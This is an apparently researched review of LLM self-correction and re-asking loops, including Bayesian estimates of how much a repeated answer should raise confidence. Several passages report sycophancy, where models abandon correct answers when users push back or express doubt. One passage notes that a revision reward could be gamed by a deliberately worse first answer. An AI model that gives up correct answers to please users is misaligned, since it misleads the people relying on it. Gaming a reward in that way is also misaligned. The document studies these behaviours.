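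Repeating the request makes the answers worse still, and even a polite request can cause much of the damage. In ten-turn MathQA conversations run by He and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost up to 11.9 points with "You are wrong" and 10.6 with "Think again", but only 5.0 with "Are you sure?". GPT-4.1-nano lost 12.4 points with "You are wrong", about twice as many as with either of the other prompts.

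Most of these experiments mix the effect of the challenge with the effect of asking again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two by replaying each conversation with the challenging sentence deleted and everything else unchanged. They tested eleven recent models, most with reasoning off or at a minimum. On moral questions, "Are you sure?" raised the share of changed answers by less than 3 percentage points on average, firmer disagreement by about 8, and a stated opposing opinion by 12 or 13. GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning can't be switched off, changed its answer only twice in 24,000 replays.

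The moral questions had no correct answers, but Huang and Zhang also used an arithmetic task in which a model tracks a counter through dozens of steps and decides whether the counter ends above a threshold. When the user confidently gave the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

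The likely reason is that only Sonnet usually redid the calculation. Under most of the challenges, the share of its replies that showed numerical work rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 85% of the replies that showed work ended on the right side of the threshold. Haiku mostly answered without showing any work, and 98% of those replies changed the answer. In one transcript, the counter's true value was 87 and the threshold was 93.5. Haiku first gave 93, which is wrong but on the right side. After the challenge, it wrote that it would recalculate carefully, but it showed no work and gave 94, which is on the wrong side.

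Two further studies suggest that the revised response may not reveal such failures. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that gave up a correct answer under pressure usually assigned a high probability to the wrong one, so their confidence after the revision did not reveal the error. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3 models under repeated pushback sometimes reasoned to the right conclusion and then gave a wrong final answer.

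A challenge is also more persuasive if it proposes a replacement answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that naming an answer in the objection made two small models follow it 46 to 49 points more often on multiple-choice questions. A review prompt that mentions a possible alternative can therefore bias the model toward it.

### Why asking again can still raise accuracy

The closest comparison between re-asking and reviewing is GPT-4 on GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues' hint loop raised its accuracy slightly, while the review loop lowered it by 6.5 points. Both loops started from nearly the same accuracy, so that can't explain the opposite results. In the hint loop, Zheng and colleagues asked the model for a new solution and never asked it to find faults. But they also used long worked examples and temperature 0, while the review loop ran at temperature 1, so the wording may not account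 for the whole difference.

The reasoning models in Tian and colleagues' experiments had two advantages. Their prompt asked for another answer without suggesting an error, and they worked through the question at length before answering. Huang and Zhang's arithmetic results suggest that the second advantage matters a great deal, because a model that recalculates can benefit even from a hostile prompt. Without recalculating, the model has only the suggestion that it was wrong to guide its new answer.

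Multiple-choice questions make it easy to switch answers without redoing any work, which may be why the worst losses in 2023 came from CommonSenseQA. But format alone doesn't determine the result. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), five revisions raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on one language task from 28% to 33% with multiple choice, but lowered it from 18% to 17% when the model wrote its own answer.

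The evidence from 2023 shows that asking a model to criticize its answer before trying again can make the answer worse, though a plain second attempt might still improve it.

### The gain reported on KOR-Bench

One published result seems to contradict all this. In *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,250 puzzles with newly invented rules. They report that self-correction raised accuracy by 10.36% on average over 16 models, and that every model improved.

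The appendix suggests why. Each revision prompt reads "Your answer is incorrect, please check your answer and provide a correct one." The paper defines the correction rate as the number of problems solved in a round divided by the number still unsolved after the previous one. That definition makes sense only if solved problems leave the loop, and the script can't identify them without the answer key. Both details suggest that Ma and colleagues used the answer key to decide when to stop, though they don't say so outright.

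If so, the loop could not damage a correct answer, and each new prompt also revealed that the model's last answer was wrong. The correction rate was highest, at 44%, on the first revision of questions about fictional worlds, which are all multiple choice, so ruling out one option makes the next guess easier. The 10.36% therefore belongs with the label-assisted gains in Huang and colleagues' table and is little evidence about a loop that has to stop by itself.

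### Unguided revision in 2025 and 2026

*RefineBench* tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. A response passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist of about ten. Without guidance, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. The models could end the loop themselves and typically did so after three or four turns, when most of their responses still failed.

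Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when the prompt listed the unmet items. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 75.8% when given the full checklist, even without being told which items had failed. The paper concludes that models can fix problems but struggle to find them. This is plausible, but the comparison probably overstates it. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution, and a prompt that states the requirements is better than one that doesn't.

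DeepSeek-R1's results also show that a later revision can do more damage than the first. The model kept 94% of what it had right in the first revision, but only 57% in the second. A keep rate measured on one revision would not have shown this drop. The model's reasoning also became much shorter after the first turn, and by the third it was mostly checking that its old answer was consistent rather than looking for another approach.

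Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They had five models revise their answers once, at temperature 0 and without labels. The tasks included SAT problems, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. The other tasks included BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table gives accuracy before and after the revision.

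| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
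| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 cases. On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and rarely broke a correct answer. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, since a model that can check its answer has a good reason to keep or replace it. Among the BBEH tasks, revision also tended to help more when answers were easier to verify.

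On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its correct answers, but its accuracy still rose because 89% of its first answers were wrong. As with GPT-4.1-nano on the same test, the gain seems to come more from guessing again than from finding errors. Stav and colleagues also used a separate critique step for BBEH and HLE but not for SAT, so part of the difference between tasks may come from the prompts. They didn't compare revision with a vote, so we don't know whether a second independent attempt would have done as well.

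These results narrow the 2023 conclusion but don't overturn it. Unguided revision can now produce large gains when the model can test its own answer, but it changes little on most open-ended work.

### Training models to revise

Training can reduce the harm. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on synthetic conversations in which a user challenges the model's answer, and this cut the loss of accuracy by 60%. The model was still less accurate after a challenge than before it.

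More recent work uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results instead of having it imitate examples. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several such methods, including SCoRe and S²R, and credits reinforcement learning with making self-correction usable. The reward needs careful design, because a model that earns a bonus for improving on its first answer could collect it by giving a worse first answer.

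*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write the code behind a chart, avoids this at the start of training. It generates one first attempt, samples many revisions of it, and updates the model only on the revisions. First attempts improved even during this stage. A later stage trains both attempts together.

Such training can also fail. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K inside several kinds of loop, and training in the Self-Refine loop collapsed after a few steps. The clearest success remains Zhang, Guo and colleagues' programming model, which learned to check and repair its own programs.

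## How much a repeated answer should raise confidence

A person running the loop on a real question sees only whether the answer changed, not how revision affects average accuracy. Zheng and colleagues treated matching answers as grounds for confidence but didn't work out how much confidence a match justifies. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The derivation below is new and doesn't come from a published paper.

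### Bayes' rule for one repeat

The calculation requires the keep rate *r* and the wrong-repeat rate *s*, which is the probability that the model repeats a wrong answer when asked again.

It also assumes that the question has exactly one right answer and that the script recognizes this answer in any format, so a model that keeps a right answer always produces a match. Finally, it assumes that *r* and *s*, measured on similar questions with the same model and prompt, apply to this question.

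Let *A* be the probability that the first answer is right. The two answers match on the right answer with probability *A* × *r*, and on a wrong one with probability (1 − *A*) × *s*. The probability that a repeated answer is right is therefore

*A* × *r* / (*A* × *r* + (1 − *A*) × *s*).

The formula is simpler in odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

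odds after a repeat = odds before × *r* / *s*.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and *r* is 0.95. The table shows how much a repeated answer should raise confidence at three values of *s*.

| *s* | Right answers that repeat | Wrong answers that repeat | Probability that a repeated answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 570 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 570 | 280 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 570 | 380 | 0.60 |

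The model keeps its right answers at the same rate in all three rows, so a high keep rate for right answers doesn't by itself make agreement informative. In the last row it keeps its wrong answers at that rate too, so a repeat leaves the probability that the answer is right at 0.60. For one repeat to raise that probability from 0.60 to at least 0.90, *s* would have to be below 0.16.

Zhang found an extreme case in the records of one run. OLMo-3-7B gave 1,301 readable answers on GSM8K and kept all of them, although only 533 were right. The script changed an answer only if the model's output explicitly called for a change, and in 432 cases it kept the answer by default because the output contained no clear decision. Both *r* and *s* were 1, so agreement gave no information about whether an answer was right.

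### Why *s* is not 1 − *c*

In the next round, the model can correct a wrong answer, repeat it, or replace it with a different wrong answer. The correction rate *c* counts only corrections, so 1 − *c* includes both repeats and new wrong answers. Only a repeat can make the loop stop on a wrong answer, because a new wrong answer leads to another round.

In a study of how models search for solutions, *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these outcomes separately. In the condition closest to re-asking, the prompt contained the model's previous response, trimmed to its last 2,000 tokens, and a request to review and correct it. The prompt did not indicate whether the response was right. The table shows what happened to wrong answers, in percent. MBPP+ is a set of short Python tasks. On the two programming tests, "repeated" means that the new program failed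 with exactly the same test output.

| Model | Test | Repeated (*s*) | Corrected (*c*) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 65.0 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 67.6 | 3.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | MBPP+ | 79.2 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 52.8 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | LiveCodeBench | 43.4 | 15.5 | 41.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | MBPP+ | 68.5 | 25.8 | 5.7 |

The last column is what remains after the other two, so it includes some responses without a readable answer. If Olmo kept 95% of its right answers on MATH-500, a repeat would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 1.8. Using 1 − *c* in place of *s* would give a factor of only 1.4.

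Chen and colleagues didn't report *r*, but since *r* can't exceed 1, a repeat can multiply the odds that the answer is correct by at most 1/*s*. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, that limit is about 1.5. The model got about 84% of these problems right on a first attempt, so a repeat could raise the probability to 89% at best.

These values of *s* depend on the weighting. The table averages within each question first. When Chen and colleagues counted every wrong answer equally, Qwen3-8B's rate on MATH-500 rose to 73.4%, partly because questions the model kept getting wrong counted for more. In independent attempts at the same questions, the same wrong answer came up only 17.3% of the time.

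On yes/no questions there is only one wrong answer, so *s* equals 1 − *c*, and published counts are enough to test the formula's prediction. In Zhang's BoolQ results, Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer twice on 2,989 questions, and 2,762 of those answers (92.4%) were right, compared with 89.3% of all its first answers. Repeated answers were therefore slightly more likely to be right, even though revision lowered this model's accuracy. When the two answers differed, the first was right 57% of the time, so a script that had to choose would have been right more often if it kept the first.

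### What the loop returns if it stops at the first repeat

The formula covers a single repeat. A loop with a stopping rule continues whenever the answer changes, so its final accuracy also depends on what happens in later rounds.

Let *x* be the probability that the loop eventually returns the right answer when its latest answer is right but has not yet repeated. Let *y* be the same probability when its latest answer is wrong. Assume that every wrong answer has the same *c* and *s*, and that the loop has no limit on rounds. Then

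*x* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *y*

*y* = *c* × *x* + (1 − *s* − *c*) × *y*.

In the first equation, a right answer either repeats, which ends the loop successfully, or changes to a wrong one. In the second, a wrong answer can become right, change to another wrong answer, or repeat, which ends the loop in failure and so adds nothing to *y*. Solving the second equation gives *y* = *c* × *x* / (*s* + *c*), which can be substituted into the first.

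With *r* = 0.95, *c* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.30, *x* is 0.969 and *y* is 0.388. A model that starts at 60% accuracy therefore ends at

0.60 × 0.969 + 0.40 × 0.388 = 0.74.

With *s* = 0.70, *x* is 0.961, *y* is 0.213 and the final accuracy is 0.66. With unlimited rounds, the accuracy would approach the limit *L* of 0.80 in both cases, because *L* doesn't depend on *s*.

The rule uses few rounds, though. With *s* = 0.30 it reaches 74% in an average of 2.65 rounds, while a loop with a fixed number of rounds would need five. With *s* = 0.70 it reaches 66% in an average of 2.18 rounds, barely better than the 65% from always stopping after two.

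The rule saves rounds because it stops revising most of the right answers early. Stopping early matters more when the model starts out accurate. In a fixed loop with the same rates, accuracy falls from 90% towards 80%, whereas stopping at the first repeat gives 91% with *s* = 0.30 and 89% with *s* = 0.70. Starting from 60%, the rule can even end above the 80% limit if *s* is below about 0.165, because wrong answers then keep changing until the model finds the right one, while right answers soon repeat and end the loop.

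A late match is less reliable than an early one. With *s* = 0.30, 69% of loops stop in round 2, and 83% of the answers they return are right. The loops that continue return the right answer only 54% of the time. Most loops with a right first answer have stopped before round 3 begins, and the latest answer is right in only 26% of those that remain. A match in round 3 multiplies the odds of being right by the same *r* / *s*, but those odds start much lower. A script that reports a confidence should therefore account for the round in which the match occurred.

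### Why a third identical answer adds less than the second

If *r* and *s* stayed constant, each further repeat would multiply the odds by the same factor. With *s* = 0.30, the probability would rise from 60% to 83% after one repeat and 94% after two. But the model is more likely to repeat some wrong answers than others, and the wrong answers that remain after a repeat tend to be the ones it is most likely to give again.

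Suppose that half the wrong answers have *s* = 0.95 and half have *s* = 0.20, for an average of 0.575. Out of 200 wrong answers, 95 of the stubborn half and 20 of the others will repeat once. The average *s* among these 115 is

(95 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.20) / 115 ≈ 0.82.

The table shows how the probability changes over several repeats, starting from 60% with *r* = 0.95, and what it would be if *s* were wrongly treated as fixed at 0.575.

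| Identical answers in a row | Average *s* for the latest repeat | Probability right | If *s* stayed at 0.575 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.575 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 74% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 75% | 87% |

The second identical answer adds 11 points and the third adds 3. Further repeats can never raise the probability above 75%, because the model repeats the stubborn wrong answers exactly as often as the right ones. Right answers also vary in how reliably the model repeats them, so *r* should rise among those that have already repeated. But *r* starts close to 1, so it has much less room to rise than *s*.

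Averages hide this kind of variation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated votes on GPT-4.1's GPQA-Diamond questions, giving every question the same average accuracy and spreading errors evenly over the wrong options. In three of four settings, the simulated vote was wrong at most 0.6% of the time. The real votes, from GPT-4.1 data, were wrong 42% to 60% of the time. Their samples were independent, but the problem applies equally to repeated answers, because a model's errors cluster on particular questions and particular answers.

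In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which tested several revision strategies over up to five passes, the information gained fell to nearly zero after the first revision. At temperature 0, with only the last answer in the prompt, it falls to exactly zero.

A model can also repeat an answer many times when it has hardly worked on the problem. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted a reasoning model every 64 tokens to get a trial answer. In one run, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 0 at each of the first 27 checks, which extended almost halfway through its reasoning. The paper describes the 0 as a placeholder that came before any real work. A rule that required three matching answers would have stopped at the third check, and one that required ten or twenty would have made the same mistake later.

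### What numerical iteration has that re-asking lacks

Stopping when successive results agree is an old practice in numerical computing, where it can come with a guarantee. To solve *x* = *g*(*x*), a program starts from a guess and applies *g* repeatedly. A solution is called a fixed point because applying *g* leaves it unchanged.

The guarantee requires *g* to be a contraction, which means that the distance between any two outputs is at most *l* times the distance between their inputs, for some fixed *l* below 1. If *g* also maps a closed interval into itself, it has exactly one fixed point there, and the program converges to that point from any starting value in the interval. Miellou, Spiteri and El Baz (2008) recall in *A new stopping criterion for linear perturbed asynchronous iterations* that when a step is at most ε, the older of the two values is within ε / (1 − *l*) of the solution.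 The newer value is within *l*ε / (1 − *l*), a classical estimate that appears in *On the iterative solution of some decomposable nonlinear operator equations* (2008).

The textbook chapter *Solving Equations by Fixed Point Iteration (of Contraction Mappings)* works through *x* = cos *x*, for which *l* is about 0.841 between −1 and 1. Starting from 0, the ninth and tenth values are 0.7504 and 0.7314, which differ by 0.019. By the bound, the tenth value is within 0.101 of the solution. The solution is about 0.7391, so the actual error is under 0.008.

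If the function is not a contraction, a small step guarantees very little. The chapter's next example is *g*(*x*) = (*x*² + 4)/5, which has fixed points at 1 and 4. Starting from either 4.001 or 3.999, the first step is only 0.0006. But the values that start from 4.001 move away from 4 and pass 5.4 by the fifteenth step, while those that start from 3.999 eventually settle at 1.

Re-asking a language model has no known contraction factor, and it can have several fixed points. If a model repeats the right answer when shown it, and also repeats a particular wrong answer when shown that one, both answers are fixed points. When two successive answers match exactly, the step between them is zero, which would mean zero error in a contraction but here shows only that the model has reached an answer it can repeat.

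A more basic difference is that people construct *g* in numerical work so that its fixed points solve the equation, whereas language models are not built so that they repeat only correct answers. Even proof that a loop always settles on one answer would therefore not show that the answer was right. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that a text settles under repeated refinement, soon reaching exact fixed points at temperature 0 but still fluctuating slightly at the default temperature. The paper recommends stopping when the changes become small, which is a sensible way to save calls whether or not the text is good.

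### How to estimate *r* and *s*

Since theory supplies no values for *r* and *s*, they have to come from questions with known answers. The measurement is simple:

1. Collect several hundred labelled questions that resemble the real ones.
2. Run two rounds on all of them with the model, prompt and temperature that the real loop will use.
3. Among the right first answers, count the share that repeat. This is *r*.
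4. Among the wrong first answers, count the share that repeat exactly. This is *s*.

Yang and colleagues estimated *r* and *c* from pairs of answers. The same pairs would also give *s* if the script saved the answers themselves as well as whether they were right. Zhang's published counts record only whether answers were right, so they give *s* only for yes/no questions.

Suppose that 300 of 500 first answers are right, and that 285 of those repeat, along with 140 of the 200 wrong ones. The repeat rate is then 0.95 for right answers (*r*) and 0.70 for wrong ones (*s*), with 95% margins of error of about 0.025 and 0.065. If we take the 60% starting accuracy as exact, a repeated answer is 65% to 69% likely to be right. The main limit on precision is the number of wrong answers. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only 25 wrong answers in 500, which increases the margin for *s* to about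 0.18. Sampling each question several times provides more pairs of first and second answers, but pairs from the same question tend to be similar, so Chen and colleagues resampled whole questions when they calculated their intervals.

The wrong answers used to estimate *s* should also be the model's own. When Yang and colleagues needed a wrong starting answer and the model hadn't produced one, they truncated a correct answer. This was reasonable for their test of where accuracy settles, but a model may abandon a truncated answer more easily than a plausible mistake of its own, which would make the estimate too low.

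If the real loop will wait for three identical answers, the test needs a third round to measure how often right and wrong answers that have already repeated once do so again. These rates may also differ between easy and hard questions or between subjects, so separate estimates help. With enough data, the simplest check is the share of matching answers that were right, which needs no formula. The two rates are still worth recording because they can be used to calculate a new estimate if the starting accuracy changes.

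A published probability may refer to something other than whether the answer is right. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use a Bayesian rule of the same form to decide when an answer reasoned in words and an answer computed by a program agree well enough to stop. They fitted the rule on 100 training problems from each of five datasets. For DeepSeek-R1, a match raised the probability that an answer was "safe" from 91.8% to 99.1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. But they also count a wrong answer as safe if a full vote over 40 samples would have been wrong too. The 99.1% is therefore the probability that stopping early does no harm compared with the vote, and the probability that the answer is right may be much lower.

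In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) derive a rule that saves samples by stopping once the model's most frequent answer is clear, whether or not that answer is right.

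## Why models repeat an answer they can see

When a model repeats wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, a match between two rounds is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Seeing the earlier answer may cause this repetition. Testing this requires two versions of the second prompt that differ only in whether the earlier answer is visible. The test can't be run on people, because they remember what they said, but a language model has only its prompt to go on. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

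### The latitude experiment

The first prompt asks for a city's latitude and offers two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model replies with only a letter. The second prompt repeats this exchange, showing either the model's letter or "xx" in its place. It then gives advice from another language model, states that model's accuracy as between 50% and 100%, and tells the first model that it can change its answer. The adviser doesn't exist, so the researchers could make the advice agree or disagree with the first answer, or replace it with "xx". The two versions of the earlier answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 conditions, and each model answered every question once in each.

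Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, answered 2,000 questions. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 500 each, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, answered 150. All ran at temperature 1. The paper lists the DeepSeek model as R1, but the file name it gives is that of an ordinary chat model. The DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with that answer than when the advice disagreed, so Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse it further.

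The no-advice condition is closest to a re-asking loop because the second prompt adds no information about the question. The table shows the percentage of first answers that the models changed.

| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer visible | Contrary advice, hidden | Contrary advice, visible | All advice, hidden | All advice, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | about 12 | 0 | 85.0 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 13.1 |
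| GPT-4o | 35.2 | 0.7 | 87.9 | 83.8 | – | – |
| o1-preview | – | – | 81.8 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 18.1 |

Kumaran and colleagues show the 12% only in a plot, but it can be calculated from their other numbers. The three kinds of advice count equally in the 32.5% average, and the rate for one kind is 85.0%, so the rates for the other two add up to 3 × 32.5 − 85.0 = 12.5 points. Agreeing advice produced almost no changes, so nearly all of the 12.5 points come from the remaining kind.

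Gemma 3 12B kept its first answer in all 12,000 trials in which it could see that answer and received no advice. About a quarter of its first answers were wrong, and it repeated those too. Both the keep rate *r* and the wrong-repeat rate *s* were therefore 1, so a match did not indicate whether the answer was right.

A match would have been stronger evidence that an answer was right with the earlier answer hidden. For a rough estimate, suppose that the model is equally accurate in both rounds, so that as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Gemma was right about 76% of the time. If 12% of its answers changed, 88% matched and about 70% were right both times, so a matching answer was right 79% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4o, which was right 77.9% of the time at first, gives 93% with the answer hidden, compared with 78% when it was visible. The 93% may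 be too high, because hiding the answer also lowered GPT-4o's confidence in its first choice and may have made its second answers less accurate.

Seeing the answer also raised the models' confidence in it. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to the two letters, rescaled to fit its actual accuracy. They then compared its final confidence in its first choice with the figure that Bayes' rule gives. Without advice, the model has no new information, so the two should be equal. For Gemma 3 12B, the average difference was 0.001 with the answer hidden and 0.210 with it visible, so seeing its own answer made the model about 21 percentage points too confident. A script that reads the model's confidence after the second round will therefore get an inflated figure.

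### Whether the model is just copying

Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the model copies the visible letter without looking at the question again. They asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task the model always gets right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time. It must have read the question again to treat the two so differently.

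This rules out blind copying only on questions where the model has a clear answer of its own. When the model only partly recalls a latitude, the visible letter may still determine its answer. Even on the easy task, the model kept about a quarter of the planted errors.

Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could look up the correct answer instead of recalling it. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when its earlier answer was visible, and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden. This suggests that models don't repeat a visible answer only because text in the prompt outweighs facts they have to recall.

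The effect disappeared when the second prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The change rates were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models have a drive to stay consistent with their own choices. That may be right, but the new prompt also included a note that the other model's accuracy was unknown. There was no such note about the model's own answers, and the note alone could be a reason to give the answer less weight.

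### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same models lost too much confidence when advice disagreed with them. With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after contrary advice by 2.58 times the amount given by Bayes' rule, but raised it after agreeing advice by only 1.1 times that rule's amount.

Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds on the first answer fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7, a probability of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. But Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 77%.

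Showing Gemma its earlier answer reduced how often it changed that answer after contrary advice, from 85.0% to 39.2%. Doing the same for GPT-4o made little difference. So a model that never changes its answer in a plain re-asking loop can still change it as soon as the prompt expresses doubt, and repeating an answer in the loop is not evidence that the model had good grounds for it.

### From one-letter answers to long reasoning

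In the abstract of the 2026 version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues report that both effects extend to reasoning tasks. The reasoning task in the 2025 version was a multiple-choice form of GSM8K, and they measured confidence using the option that came immediately after "My answer is:". The questions required reasoning, but the answer format gave the model little room to reason before answering, as did the answer-only prompts in the hint loops.

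Models that reason at length do sometimes change an answer they can see, since Multi-round Thinking could not have improved their scores otherwise. Excluding trials with contrary advice, o1-preview changed its answer an average of about 9% of the time when the answer was visible and 23% when it was hidden. It was less rigid than Gemma, but seeing its answer still removed more than half of the changes. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B repeated its wrong answers far more often after seeing its previous response than in independent attempts.

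Reasoning models can also see their earlier answers within a single round, because a long chain of reasoning often continues after reaching an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this continued reasoning in 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. Another language model marked every point where the chain reached a possible answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

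Kang and colleagues call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays right or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective.

These percentages understate how much reflection helps, because many first answers were already right, and a chain that gives the same right answer six times adds five confirmatory reflections to the count. The change in accuracy is a better measure. The text after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The second round of Multi-round Thinking raised accuracy by a similar 1.5 to 3.9 points on AIME 2024. Starting over with only the old answer in view therefore helped about as much as continuing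 the old chain, although the models and tests differ.

The models reflected more on easy tests than on hard ones, so repeated checking is a poor sign that an answer needed checking. Kang and colleagues also built a method that stops the reasoning after a few plausible answers. It used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%.

Training on reflections seems to improve a model's first answer more than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning chains cut off after one to six answers, keeping the number of training tokens the same. Models trained on chains with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

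### Errors in the model's own turn

A model may keep a wrong answer because it can't find the error, or because it doesn't look for errors in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, distinguished these causes by putting the same error in different places. In one version, the model's reply already begins with a mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the same mistake.

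Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after the same error in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, the blind spot was 97% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13% for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. At least half the examples in the ordinary training sets contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the median example contained 30 in one large set of reasoning chains and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning chains reduced its blind spot by 76%.

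The models could also correct many of the errors without additional training. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off rose from 11.7% to 86.8% correct, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on.

Planted errors exaggerate the practical benefit, though. A model that would never have written 1 + 1 = 3 can easily recognize it as wrong. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. The test also contains no right answers, so it doesn't show how often a model would abandon a right answer moved to the user's message.

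Re-asking scripts usually put the earlier answer in the user's message, which is the better place by this measure. Tian and colleagues' prompt does this too, but it labels the answer as the assistant's. Tsui's experiment varied which turn contained the answer but not how the answer was labeled, so it doesn't show whether that label brings back some of the blind spot.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

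The latitude experiment suggests a simple remedy, telling the model that the earlier answer came from someone else, but this false label can introduce its own bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models rated texts labelled as their own higher than texts labelled as another model's. Relative to unlabelled texts, six models both raised the scores of texts labelled as their own and lowered the scores of texts labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Leaving out the author therefore seems safer than giving a false one.

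An earlier answer still influences the model when the prompt doesn't say who wrote it, especially if the prompt includes the working. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had models review a "proposed solution" by another model and told them it might be wrong. They tested 48 pairs from 12 open models, nearly always with reasoning switched off.

One question was how many whole numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then listed them only up to 29 and answered 10.

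Reviewers often ended up with a wrong answer after seeing another model's wrong solution, even when they had answered correctly alone. In these cases, the final answer was right only 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model, and 17% when it was the weaker one. When reviewers saw their own correct solution instead, they kept the right answer over 90% of the time. That needn't mean they favour their own text, because they had reached those answers unaided and would probably do so again.

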